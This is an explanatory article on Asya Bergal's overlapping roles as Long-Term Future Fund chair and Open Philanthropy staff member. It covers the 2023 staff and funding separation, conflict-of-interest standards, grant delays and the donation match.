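# Asya Bergal's two roles at Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and the 2023 separation

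## The two organisations and Bergal's two jobs

EA Funds ran four donor-supported grantmaking funds. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), paid for much small-scale work on AI safety. Its chair, Asya Bergal, had also worked since April 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker. In August 2023, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy announced steps to separate their staff and finances, and Bergal was to step down as LTFF chair that October.

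### Open Philanthropy and EA Funds

Both organisations belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and Good Ventures continued to supply most of its money. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

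EA Funds worked on a far smaller scale. In 2022 it moved over $35 million through a fund for animal welfare, a fund for global health and development, the LTFF, and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supports projects that build the effective altruism community. It started in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, and left in 2020. Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that EA Funds' head, Caleb Parikh, was its only full-time employee.

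EA Funds was a project of Effective Ventures (EV), not a separate legal entity. EV explained when it was looking for new trustees that it was a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that also housed CEA, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the pledge organisation Giving What We Can. In a comment on a job advertisement that the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) published in October of that year, a contractor for EA Funds wrote that the organisation raised its own money, set its own strategy and did its own hiring, but shared EV's payroll and accounting, had EV's lawyers review its official posts, and paid EV's operations team to disburse grants. Another commenter replied that the EV board could presumably dismiss everyone at EA Funds and, as far as they knew, had once held a veto over grants. The contractor accepted that EV had real oversight, but doubted how much a power matters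 if nobody uses it.

The LTFF was the longtermist fund of the four, so it gave great weight to the welfare of future generations. In December 2020 it described its purpose as reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics. It favoured individuals and young projects over established organisations. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, lists $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast with AI safety researchers, $100,000 towards two years of one mathematician's alignment research, and $316,000 for SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs promising researchers with mentors.

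The LTFF relied on smaller donors until its grantmaking outgrew their donations. In the second half of 2021 it applied to institutions for funding, and at the end of that year it received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on catastrophic risk. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, the report on the grants of late 2021, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues expected to rely mainly on larger funders from then on. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 percent of the LTFF's funding in 2022. In 2026 the fund's managers decided to step back, and EA Funds announced its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

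### How an application became a grant

Anyone could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund through a form on its website. The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, usually a part-time evaluator with a main job elsewhere, who acted as its principal investigator. According to a 2023 post the fund wrote for donors, the investigator then weighed the project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold.

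The threshold changed with the money available. It was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 after that. An application with scores of 4 and 1, averaging 2.5, would have passed easily in the summer of 2022 and failed a year later. Managers mostly judged whether an application would pass and did not try to estimate its value per dollar exactly, so their scores were rough except near the threshold.

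Formally, the managers only recommended grants. The charity that housed the fund had to confirm that a grant was proper before paying it. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) described this step when CEA was still the host.

In practice, by 2023 most applications were evaluated by just one manager, and Bergal, as chair, gave those a second look. She therefore had some part in most of the fund's decisions, including on applications she had not investigated herself.

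### From fund manager to chair

Bergal joined the LTFF as a manager in June 2020. Matt Wage was then chair, and the team of five volunteers ran three application rounds a year, with roughly 50 applications in each. Between December 2020 and February 2021, EA Funds privately recruited managers for its funds. Existing managers could reapply, and there were 66 new candidates. Vollmer and SamDeere wrote in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* that EA Funds chose managers based on work tests, past experience in grantmaking or related areas, and references, and appointed them for two years. Wage left, and Bergal became chair in February 2021.

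Two months later, in April 2021, she joined Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Community Growth team, which made grants to bring more people into work on the long-term future. On her Effective Altruism Forum profile, under the name abergal, she described herself as a Program Associate at Open Philanthropy and chair of the LTFF, and wrote that she split her time evenly between AI and community-building. She worked for the LTFF as a volunteer, as did the other Open Philanthropy employees at EA Funds.

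Bergal already chaired the Long-Term Future Fund when Open Philanthropy, EA Funds' largest institutional donor, hired her, so EA Funds did not pick its chair from its donor's staff. The two organisations then let her hold both roles for more than two years.

Bergal had earlier worked as a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, and as a trader and software engineer at a cryptocurrency hedge fund. Her staff page at Coefficient Giving now lists her as Associate Program Officer for Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

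### How the chair's job grew

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The average grant hardly changed, going from about $38,000 to $34,600. The total grew because applications rose fourfold and the approval rate rose from 16 percent to 30 percent. Applications were still increasing, from a monthly average of 35 in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023.

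Bergal was responsible for some of this. The biggest change she pushed for was accepting applications at any time instead of in three fixed rounds, an idea she credited to Ozzie Gooen. She thought this had considerably increased the fund's impact by bringing in projects that other funders would have missed because they either kept fixed rounds or supported a narrower range of work.

Rolling applications also made the fund harder to run. Managers with demanding jobs elsewhere had been able to set aside a few busy weeks for each round, but now every application had its own deadline and the work was continuous. Managers generally gave three to ten hours a week, often less than the minimum of five that the fund asked for, and had no formal superior to hold them to it. Many left to concentrate on their main work. Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Becca Kagan all joined after Bergal did and later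 left.

Much of the strain fell on Bergal as chair. She recalled that when she joined, the chair was "just a slightly special fund manager" who assigned applications. By 2023 she was also tracking deadlines, checking colleagues' evaluations, recruiting managers and writing policies for newcomers. Inexperienced evaluators took up the most of her time, so turnover added to her work. Bergal described the result as "half-heartedly managing a small team" whose members rarely dealt with one another. The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but a few applicants waited far longer. She took a fair share of the blame for the delays.

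The advertisement for her successor described a full-time job. Besides managing the evaluators and making final decisions, the new chair would set strategy, lead fundraising, look after relations with donors and other foundations, and guard against abuse of power by managers or grantees. Bergal had been doing a smaller version of this job alongside her post at Open Philanthropy.

### What the fund stopped publishing

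The LTFF had been known for long payout reports in which managers explained their reasons for each grant. Bergal stopped requiring these reports because evaluating grants already overwhelmed the managers, and the fund relied on a public database of grants instead. She had hoped managers would keep writing reports voluntarily, but later said it was obvious in hindsight that they would not without active encouragement.

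The other change let grantees keep their grants out of the public record altogether. Only two grantees in the report on late 2021 had asked for this. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of 327 grantees did, and their grants came to $1.41 million, or 11 percent of the money the fund recommended.

Bergal defended both decisions by arguing that the fund could spend the same hours either adding to public knowledge about grantmaking or making more good grants, and she had always believed more in making grants. She also thought that optional reporting had attracted better applications. A commenter on her *Reflections* objected that this argument left out fundraising. A foundation that makes an anonymous grant at least knows where its own money went, whereas the LTFF's donors were members of the public, who learned no more than anyone else. The objection has force for a fund that depends on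 donations, and Bergal expected reports to become more frequent as the LTFF did more independent fundraising. Another commenter, from EA Funds, agreed that the fund fell short of the ideal but thought it compared well with other established grantmakers, including Open Philanthropy.

### Other people with posts on both sides

Max Daniel also linked the two organisations. He joined the EAIF in March 2021, became its chair in the middle of that year, and joined the same Open Philanthropy team as Bergal in November 2022. Like her, he was already a fund chair when Open Philanthropy hired him. From then until August 2023, two of the four EA Funds chairs were Open Philanthropy employees.

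Both reported there to Claire Zabel, the senior programme officer in charge of longtermist community growth. Zabel was also a trustee of EV UK, the British half of the charity group that housed EA Funds. She had been on its board since 2019, according to Effective Ventures' *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*. As a trustee, she met Parikh regularly throughout his time at EA Funds, heard his updates, and advised him on daily business and the organisation's direction.

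| Person | Post at EA Funds or EV | Post at Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Asya Bergal | LTFF manager from June 2020, chair from February 2021 | Longtermist EA Community Growth team from April 2021 |
| Max Daniel | EAIF manager from March 2021, chair from mid-2021 | Longtermist EA Community Growth team from November 2022 |
| Claire Zabel | EV UK trustee from 2019, regular adviser to Parikh | Senior programme officer for longtermist community growth, supervisor of Bergal and Daniel |

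The overlap also involved Zabel, who supervised the chairs of two funds in their paid work and sat on a board with final authority over the organisation that ran those funds. Parikh had no post at Open Philanthropy but took regular advice from one of its senior staff. EA Funds listed all of these ties in the August 2023 announcement.

### The collapse of FTX and the approach to separation

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 after a rush of customer withdrawals, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud (InvestmentNews, *Bankman-Fried gets 25 years in prison for FTX fraud*). FTX's philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had supported AI safety and biosecurity projects, but its team resigned that November with many promised grants unpaid (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

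Immediately after the collapse, more people applied to the LTFF, and each decision became harder because rejected applicants had fewer other places to seek funding. At least one manager was too busy with the aftermath to do much else. The fund raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. Bergal thought the fund had been significantly less reliable in the eight months after the collapse.

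Parikh wrote that after the Future Fund, a major funder, shut down, he and Open Philanthropy both became more interested in having a grantmaker that was "legibly independent" of Open Philanthropy, meaning that outsiders could check its independence for themselves. Early in 2023, Open Philanthropy staff approached him with proposals for achieving this, and they worked with him on the changes the two organisations announced in August.

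## Conflict of interest: what the double role did and did not create

EA Funds and Open Philanthropy did not accuse anyone of misconduct when they announced their separation in August 2023. A person can have a conflict of interest without acting on it, so Bergal's two roles could have been a problem even if all her decisions were sound.

### Kinds of conflict

Under the OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service*, public officials have an actual conflict of interest if their private interests could improperly influence how they do their jobs, even if that influence never occurs. A conflict is apparent if the interests only seem capable of such influence, and potential if it would arise only once the official took on further responsibilities. If a private interest has in fact compromised an official's work, the guidelines class the case as misconduct or abuse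 of office instead.

The same terms apply to grantmaking. A fund manager has an actual conflict when he judges his sister's application, and a potential one when a colleague judges it instead. If the applicant is a stranger who shares his surname, the conflict is only apparent.

A conflict of interest need not involve money. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, uses the term "conflict of loyalty" in its guidance *Conflicts of interest* for a trustee who stands to gain nothing but owes a duty to someone else, such as an employer, that could influence a decision or appear to. The Commission says a conflict does not reflect on trustees' integrity if they address it properly. Bergal was not a trustee, but the Commission considers the principles largely the same for staff.

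Two jobs can also compete for a person's time, which universities call a conflict of commitment. Even a completely impartial chair could have one. The University of Iowa's *Conflict of Commitment* defines it as outside professional work, paid or unpaid, that may interfere with an employee's duties or appear to, even if the work is valuable to the university. The university's detailed policy, *Conflicts of Commitment* (2025), calls the conflict actual once the outside work does interfere, and potential if it would interfere only after a change in circumstances.

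### What the two organisations' policies covered

The LTFF's rules dealt with ties between fund managers and applicants. In February 2020 a fund manager posted a draft policy for comment, *Request for Feedback*, which supplemented CEA's rules on direct financial and professional ties to grantees. Under the draft, managers had to step aside if an applicant was a close relative or a current or recent romantic partner. They only had to disclose the tie if the applicant was a housemate or close friend, or if they were evaluating the applicant for an unrelated job or grant. Bergal could later have been in this last situation whenever someone applied to both the LTFF and her team at Open Philanthropy.

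Several commenters thought the draft too lax. One wanted managers to withdraw from decisions about any close friend or active collaborator. The drafter replied that usually only one or two people on the fund knew enough about a project to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. If they withdrew, their colleagues would have to take their word for the grant or turn it down, because the whole fund could not spend more than about an hour on each one. The drafter also cited Open Philanthropy as a funder that was reluctant to exclude staff with conflicts. Another commenter doubted the comparison, because Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few individuals who could ask it for private details, whereas the LTFF's donors could see only what the fund published.

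By January 2022 EA Funds had moved towards recusal. Jonas Vollmer, who ran it before Parikh, posted a "beta version" of its internal policy. The policy covered any relationship, including a close working relationship, that could seriously bias a manager's judgement or appear to. Managers had to tell the chair about a conflict, and by default they took no part in discussing the grant or voting on it. A chair with a conflict told the executive director and asked someone else, such as the chair of another fund, to oversee the grant. If nobody else could evaluate an application well, EA Funds preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to no evaluation. It did not require managers to disclose conflicts in public reports.

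Vollmer's version has no rule about ties to the fund's own donors, the kind of tie Bergal had. One of its safeguards also became weaker once Max Daniel, the chair of the EAIF, joined Open Philanthropy. If Bergal had needed another chair to oversee a decision involving her employer, Daniel would have had the same employer.

Open Philanthropy had a more elaborate procedure, at least as summarised on its website in 2025. Staff who investigate grants list relationships and financial interests that might cause conflicts, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides what each conflict requires, from telling the other approvers to withdrawing from the investigation. Staff need prior approval for outside pay, but Bergal's work for the LTFF was unpaid. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the organisation stopped publishing such relationships by default in August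 2017 and removed most earlier disclosures from its website, so outsiders rarely see the results of this process. However, Bergal listed both of her roles on her public Forum profile.

### Loyalty to an employer that funded the fund

Bergal's employer was a major donor to the fund she chaired. She had a conflict of loyalty by the Charity Commission's definition, because her duty to Open Philanthropy could at least have seemed to influence her decisions for the LTFF. This would have mattered more for some decisions than others. Open Philanthropy had a stake when the fund asked it for money, and might have had one when the fund considered an organisation that Open Philanthropy had turned down or a project critical of Open Philanthropy. In such cases the conflict was arguably actual in the OECD's sense. A grant covering a few months' salary for an unknown researcher raised no obvious conflict.

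Parikh offered some reassurance in the EA Funds announcement, writing that Open Philanthropy's employees did their fund work as volunteers, that its grants to EA Funds carried minimal restrictions, and that as an organisation it had limited visibility into what the funds did.

The lack of pay is the weakest of these points. Bergal had no LTFF salary to protect, but of the two organisations, only the donor paid her. The light restrictions are a stronger point because they gave her few conditions to enforce for Open Philanthropy. On visibility, Parikh himself noted that Bergal and Daniel could see a great deal of certain parts of EA Funds. How much Open Philanthropy knew therefore depended partly on what they passed on, which outsiders could not check. Their supervisor, Zabel, also heard regular updates from Parikh.

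The two organisations' similar aims reduced the risk. The Charity Commission considers that conflicts of loyalty between closely linked charities are often minor when their purposes are alike, and both Open Philanthropy and the LTFF wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. But some donors may have chosen the LTFF because they wanted a different view from Open Philanthropy's on how to do that. Parikh hoped that separation would make EA Funds feel "less beholden" to Open Philanthropy and free to pursue work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. This suggests that EA Funds had felt some constraint, though he did not say whether it came from the shared staff or from Open Philanthropy's money.

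Bergal's role as chair also created a conflict in the other direction, because it gave her an interest in her employer treating the fund generously. Parikh mentioned an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds, but did not name that person or say whether Bergal took part in the evaluation.

Neither Bergal's colleagues nor the Forum commenters who criticised the fund alleged that her job at Open Philanthropy had improperly influenced a particular grant. The lack of such an allegation is somewhat reassuring, because several of them were frank about the fund's other failings. But it is far from proof that no grant was improperly influenced, since the fund had stopped requiring managers to explain their grants in public, and outsiders could rarely see who had made a decision or why.

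### Deference to Open Philanthropy's judgement

The fund could also have lost independence if its managers trusted Open Philanthropy's opinion over their own. Parikh wrote that several fund managers had wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he thought necessary. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds did not think it necessary either, so in these cases the pressure to defer came from inside EA Funds.

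Becca Kagan, a former manager, wrote in a comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that part-time managers had little time to assess new organisations with large budgets or unfamiliar plans, so they were more likely to defer to Open Philanthropy's evaluation of the person or organisation. She thought the lack of time also led them to rely on personal networks, which favoured applicants they already knew. Kagan had left because of her work on the EV board after FTX collapsed, and she did not return because she had become sceptical of funding that moved mostly within existing social circles with little supervision.

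A reader later asked whether partial funding from Open Philanthropy was a strong sign of a project's value. "Nah," replied Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a question session with the fund's managers. Linch Zhang had volunteered for the fund since early 2022 and was by then working for EA Funds almost full-time. He said that Open Philanthropy's evaluations did not play a large role in his own, though he was happy to use them to save time, and he went on to list some exceptions:

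- If Open Philanthropy had already funded a project, he spent less time checking it for risks that he thought Open Philanthropy was good at avoiding, such as damage to reputations.
- In technical areas where it had experience, such as biosecurity, he might ask it to explain a decision, because its staff often knew important facts that he did not.
- The LTFF did less evaluation of organisations that Open Philanthropy already funded. Zhang believed that Open Philanthropy did not want to support an organisation directly and then again through its grants to the LTFF. This did not apply to individuals.

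The last of these limited the fund's independence most, because a donor's preference affected which applications the fund examined closely. The first two describe one manager's habits. The last practice also qualifies Parikh's remark about minimal restrictions, since the LTFF adjusted its work to its donor's wishes whether or not the grant terms required it. Zhang hoped that Open Philanthropy's new method of matching other people's donations would end the practice. Bergal's employment was not the cause, by his account, and a chair with no connection to Open Philanthropy would have had the same reason to accept it.

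Zhang also recalled that in 2021 and 2022 the LTFF had tried to adopt a "shared longtermist bar", which in practice meant setting its standard for grants close to Open Philanthropy's. A good argument for a common standard is that a funder with a much lower one pays for weak projects while better ones elsewhere go without money. The fund could still disagree with Open Philanthropy about which projects met the standard. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who ran the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong, said in the same session that he disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions.

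Kagan's and Zhang's accounts are compatible. Kagan was describing applications from large or unfamiliar organisations, which took longest to assess, and Zhang also used Open Philanthropy's work when it saved him time. Since the deference came largely from a lack of time, replacing the chair would not have been enough to end it.

### Information that passed between the jobs

Bergal's double role could have been useful to both organizations. In her *Reflections*, she described benefits to Open Philanthropy. Reading the LTFF's applications gave her a sense of what people wanted to work on, and therefore what Open Philanthropy might fund. Her experience at the LTFF also led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to make grants faster, simplify its systems and look into certain areas sooner.

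Applicants gained less from the double role. In August 2023 the LTFF was asking for donations to fund projects that one manager considered among the best he had seen. In Zhang's question session, a reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't fund them, given that the LTFF's chair worked there and must have known about them.

Bergal, speaking for herself, estimated that only around 10 percent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. She guessed that the best unfunded projects were mostly direct work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy had no open application process for such work, though it found and funded some people in other ways. It had only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. Bergal and many of her colleagues were so short of time that she would not conclude a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy had not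 funded it.

Another reply from the LTFF said that having a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy had "helped less than one might naively think". Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating every good application that the LTFF could not afford to fund. The two organizations were working out a way to share applications so that Open Philanthropy could look at some of them without being obliged to.

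Habryka attributed the problem to staffing. He first guessed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 50 to 100 grants a year with three or four people. After a colleague questioned his numbers, he said he had forgotten about half the team and raised his estimate to 350 to 450 grants and seven or eight full-time staff. The LTFF made around 250 grants a year with the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff. On the corrected figures, each person on the Open Philanthropy team handled roughly 44 to 64 grants a year, compared with about 167 at the LTFF. At its own rate, Open Philanthropy would have needed four to six more people to take on the LTFF's grants. The colleague estimated that Open Philanthropy's grants were 10 to 20 times larger, and Habryka agreed that this explained much of the difference.

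Bergal's 10 percent is an informal estimate that covers only the stronger applicants. If it is about right, the two funders were mostly considering different strong applicants, so she would seldom have seen the same one in both jobs. The low overlap also fits Zabel's remark that the LTFF had often supported valuable projects that Open Philanthropy had not come across itself.

### Competition for the chair's time

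There is clearer evidence that the double role caused harm by dividing Bergal's time than by compromising her impartiality. Zhang attributed some of the LTFF's "past dysfunctions" to her being unsure whether her work there did more good than her day job. He would have expected her fifth hour of the week at the LTFF to be worth more than her fortieth at Open Philanthropy, but admitted that he did not know which projects she was responsible for there. He ranked reliability among the most important qualities for her successor, because a chair can easily delay everyone else's work. He ruled himself out partly because he thought he lacked it.

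Bergal wrote that she had become more of a bottleneck as applications increased, and included herself among the people whose hours were unreliable. She described the general difficulty of doing part-time work on top of a main job, but did not say that her job at Open Philanthropy was the reason for either problem.

The fund's recent median response time was 29 days, while the mean over its whole history was 54 days. Bergal warned that the mean was very unstable, and the two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that a small number of applicants waited for months. The fund still promised on its application form to answer within eight weeks, and typically within four.

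One commenter in the question session argued that a fund that missed its own deadlines did not have its basic work under control. Zhang called this "very fair". Parikh disagreed, saying he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and other funders, and another commenter with fundraising experience guessed that most foundations took longer than two months. Habryka blamed the delays on a roughly fivefold rise in the number of grants over the previous year or two. The first commenter replied that this was enough time to adapt. The delays were still a problem for applicants who had planned around the date on the LTFF's form, even though the fund may well have been quicker than most.

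Bergal blamed part-time staffing, rolling applications, the collapse of FTX and the fund's difficulty in hiring. She thought she had contributed to the hiring difficulty because she was not convinced that people doing good work on AI safety should give up time to evaluate grants, and so had not been very persuasive when recruiting them. Hiring weaker evaluators did not help, because she could not tell how far to trust their summaries and ended up reading the full applications herself. In the question session, she suggested that the fund return to fixed rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, particularly a chair, within a few months.

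Bergal therefore had a conflict of commitment, and probably an actual one by the University of Iowa's standard, since both she and Zhang thought her limited attention had affected the fund. Any demanding day job could have had this effect. Her job at Open Philanthropy was unusual because it also involved judging grants, and Open Philanthropy had far more money to give away, so she could have spent her LTFF hours on larger grants.

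### The precedent of Nick Beckstead

The LTFF already had this problem under its first manager, Nick Beckstead. He was a programme officer at Open Philanthropy and ran both the LTFF and a fund for the effective altruism community from their launch in 2017. In *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, Gaensbauer (2018) complained that the two funds had made only one grant each, of about $14,000 and $83,000, while roughly $1.6 million in total remained unspent. Beckstead had said he lacked the time to vet unsolicited proposals for small projects and expected to make grants about once a year.

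Beckstead replied that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, and had focused on his work there because it had more money to give. He had just recommended grants that would use up all the money in the two funds. In a longer reply, he said he had found fewer new organisations worth supporting than he expected, while Open Philanthropy's support for established ones had grown. Gaensbauer accepted this, rejected any suggestion of bad faith and blamed CEA, which ran the funds at the time, for communicating poorly with donors.

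Beckstead was already preparing to step down. In a statement published by CEA (2018), he recommended successors who could not make most of their grants through other means and who had more reason to give the funds their attention. CEA had originally assumed managers from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell would easily find good grants that their employers were reluctant to make. It now said this had not always been true, and it worried about how having all its managers come from those two organisations affected the range of views in funding decisions.

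Bergal's position differed from Beckstead's in some ways. She joined Open Philanthropy only after she had become chair, and her fund found plenty of projects that Open Philanthropy had not. The fund made hundreds of grants under Bergal and struggled to answer applicants on time, whereas the money had gone unspent for long periods under Beckstead. When CEA announced Beckstead's departure, it planned to try committees, in which several people might recommend a fund's grants. By 2023 the LTFF had a team of managers, but most of their decisions still had to wait for Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy.

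## Dependence on one funder and the donation match

Bergal's departure would reduce the overlap in staff, but the LTFF would still depend on Open Philanthropy for much of its money. Funder concentration means that many projects in a field depend on one source of money or one set of judgements. One donor's share of a budget is the easiest part to measure. Separate funders can also share one judgement if they defer to the same organisation or start from the same assumptions. A dominant funder can also affect what people say, because applicants who expect to need its money may avoid criticising it.

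These problems do not always occur together. A fund could get nearly all its money from one donor and still disagree with that donor constantly, while a fund with hundreds of small donors could copy Open Philanthropy's decisions.

### Open Philanthropy's share of the money

EA Funds published two figures for Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's funding in 2022. Bergal and colleagues put it at about 45 percent. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, a later fundraising post by Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (Linch and calebp, 2023), put it at 40 percent and the EAIF's share at 84 percent. The post reported total donations of $7.4 million to the LTFF and $10 million to the EAIF, so Open Philanthropy gave roughly $3 million to the first and $8.4 million to the second. Using 45 percent would add only about $370,000 to the LTFF amount.

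In 2022, the LTFF paid out $12 million and the EAIF paid out $13 million, in both cases more than the fund took in. Open Philanthropy's donations that year equalled about a quarter of the LTFF's payments and two-thirds of the EAIF's.

Most of this support came as fixed-size grants. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* (2022) lists $7,783,000 over two years for the two funds together. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $4,929,000 for the EAIF alone, which probably explains much of the difference between the funds. In May 2023, three months before the separation, it recommended another $3,370,000 for regranting and operating expenses, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* (2023).

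Open Philanthropy also covered EA Funds' entire operations budget in the year before the announcement. Operations cost about $700,000 a year for all four funds. Between 60 and 80 percent went to Effective Ventures for legal work, technology and paying out grants, and the rest covered Parikh's salary, contractors, and the fund managers who were not volunteers. The budget equaled about 2 percent of the $35 million that EA Funds moved in 2022, but without it, even a fund with plenty of other donors would have needed a new way to pay its grantees.

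### The shortage of other funders

The case for separation began with the state of funding after FTX collapsed. Linch and calebp wrote that there was a significant shortage of independent funders, and that Open Philanthropy was the main source of money for the kinds of projects they supported. Donations from the public had also fallen, which they attributed to the collapse and poor returns on technology shares and cryptocurrency.

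They were asking for money when they wrote this, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. They also admitted that any particular grant they highlighted would quite probably have been funded elsewhere in some form. Still, the LTFF did work that few others did. In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, Linch (2024) reviewed the alternatives for someone seeking a small grant for technical AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's grants in that area usually ranged from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars into the millions. A Schmidt Futures programme excluded research on catastrophic risks, and government and company schemes were often short-lived or had large minimum grants. Linch did not cover the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the LTFF.

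Linch also recalled serious talks in January 2022 about closing the LTFF and handing its main functions to another organisation. Nearly three years later, many of the proposed replacements had not appeared. This makes the shortage more believable, though it may not last. In August 2026, EA Funds cited an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending.

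### Willingness to disagree

Parikh hoped the separation would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and thought this would be good for Open Philanthropy too. A small project that criticises its main funder risks losing its next grant, or may believe it does. Criticism is less risky if a second funder would judge the project on its merits.

The announcement gave no example of anyone who had stayed silent for this reason. Such cases would be hard to find, because people who are afraid to criticise a funder are unlikely to say so. Bergal's two roles could have made the problem worse. Someone who had criticised Open Philanthropy and then applied to the LTFF would have found an Open Philanthropy employee chairing the fund, however fairly Bergal treated the application.

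A second funder gives applicants an alternative, but they can still be wary of offending either one. In a comment on EA Funds' announcement, JJ Hepburn wrote that experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to shut down AI Safety Support, and that Hepburn "might find the courage" to say more publicly. Parikh apologised for the negative experience and asked for feedback. In another reply, he acknowledged that the imbalance of power might lead grantees to accept a deal they would rather refuse.

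### A second judge

Zabel, writing for Open Philanthropy, said it wanted to encourage other grantmakers to guard against its "own potential blindspots".

The benefit of a second judge depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly rejects 30 percent of good projects. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will reject only 9 percent of good projects (0.3 × 0.3). If the second judge always agrees with the first, both will still reject 30 percent, so the second judge adds work but no benefit.

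Adding a second funder can also make harmful projects more likely to get money. If each of two funders mistakenly approves 10 percent of harmful projects, and their mistakes are unrelated, 19 percent will get money from at least one of them. This is a form of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a bad action to become more likely as more people are able to take it alone. Linch and calebp listed the problem among the things they tried to keep in mind. Funders therefore have a reason to share warnings about a project even when they decide separately.

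Linch and calebp described a substantial overlap in worldview between the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, and said people at EA Funds disagreed about how hard to push for diversity. They did not expect Bergal's departure to change the fund's outlook much, though they thought it would make the fund a bit less prone to errors correlated with Open Philanthropy's. They set the EAIF's target at $800,000 a month because they believed that this much of its past spending would have met Open Philanthropy's bar for community-building projects.

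Some organisations did not get a second opinion. In 2021 Vollmer described a tentative policy of avoiding overlap between the EAIF's grantees and Open Philanthropy's, partly because funding from both could give a project more than Open Philanthropy had deliberately chosen to give it. The policy saved duplicate work, but it also gave Open Philanthropy's view of how much a project should receive priority over the EAIF's.

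There is better evidence that the LTFF would fund some projects Open Philanthropy would avoid. In a comment on Linch's 2024 post, Habryka listed projects he thought the LTFF would consider but Open Philanthropy would hesitate to fund through Good Ventures because of the publicity. They included high-school programmes, advocacy for pausing AI, a right-leaning AI think tank, work on digital sentience, and the prediction market Manifold Markets. Habryka was guessing, and another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had previously funded one of the high-school programmes. The LTFF gave Manifold $200,000 in February 2022, when Bergal was chair, so it was already willing to fund some unusual projects before the separation.

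EA Funds was unclear about whether it wanted more diversity of perspectives. The announcement listed a greater range of perspectives first among the possible benefits, and a commenter on the EA Funds post asked how EA Funds would ensure it. Parikh answered that there were no explicit plans to increase it. He wrote that he did not intend to work deliberately against Open Philanthropy's perspective, but to find the most cost-effective grants according to the fund's own worldview. The commenter replied that this made the announcement feel a little misleading. Parikh called the criticism fair, removed the line about having no plans, and said he had misread the question. In a later report on the fund's grants, Zhang and Parikh again named diversity as a purpose of the separation.

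The two positions are compatible, because a fund can add variety by making its own decisions without trying to be different. But the variety then depends on whom the fund hires and how much they defer, and Parikh said he was looking mainly for grantmaking skill and good reasoning.

Asking people to give through a fund also concentrates decisions about money, because donors to the LTFF leave the choice of projects to a handful of managers. Linch and calebp listed this among the reasons not to donate, and did not expect it to change. Evan Hubinger, a former LTFF manager, had the same reservation when he gave to the LTFF through Manifund, a site that lets selected individuals distribute donors' money. He thought sending that money back to an established grantmaker partly defeated the purpose, but decided that the LTFF's shortage of funds justified it. Pooling reduces concentration if donors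 would otherwise have followed Open Philanthropy, but increases it if they would have decided for themselves.

### How the match worked

From 2 August 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that eligible donors gave to the LTFF or the EAIF. The offer lasted six months, and Open Philanthropy would give each fund at most $3.5 million. It said it might continue matching afterwards, plausibly at a lower rate, but did not promise to.

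Open Philanthropy would not match money from funders who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel explained in a footnote to the EA Funds announcement that matching such donors could make the funds more dependent on existing major donors. The match was meant to give more weight to people outside Open Philanthropy who had assessed the funds and thought they were worth supporting. Zabel warned readers not to treat the match as a strong independent endorsement.

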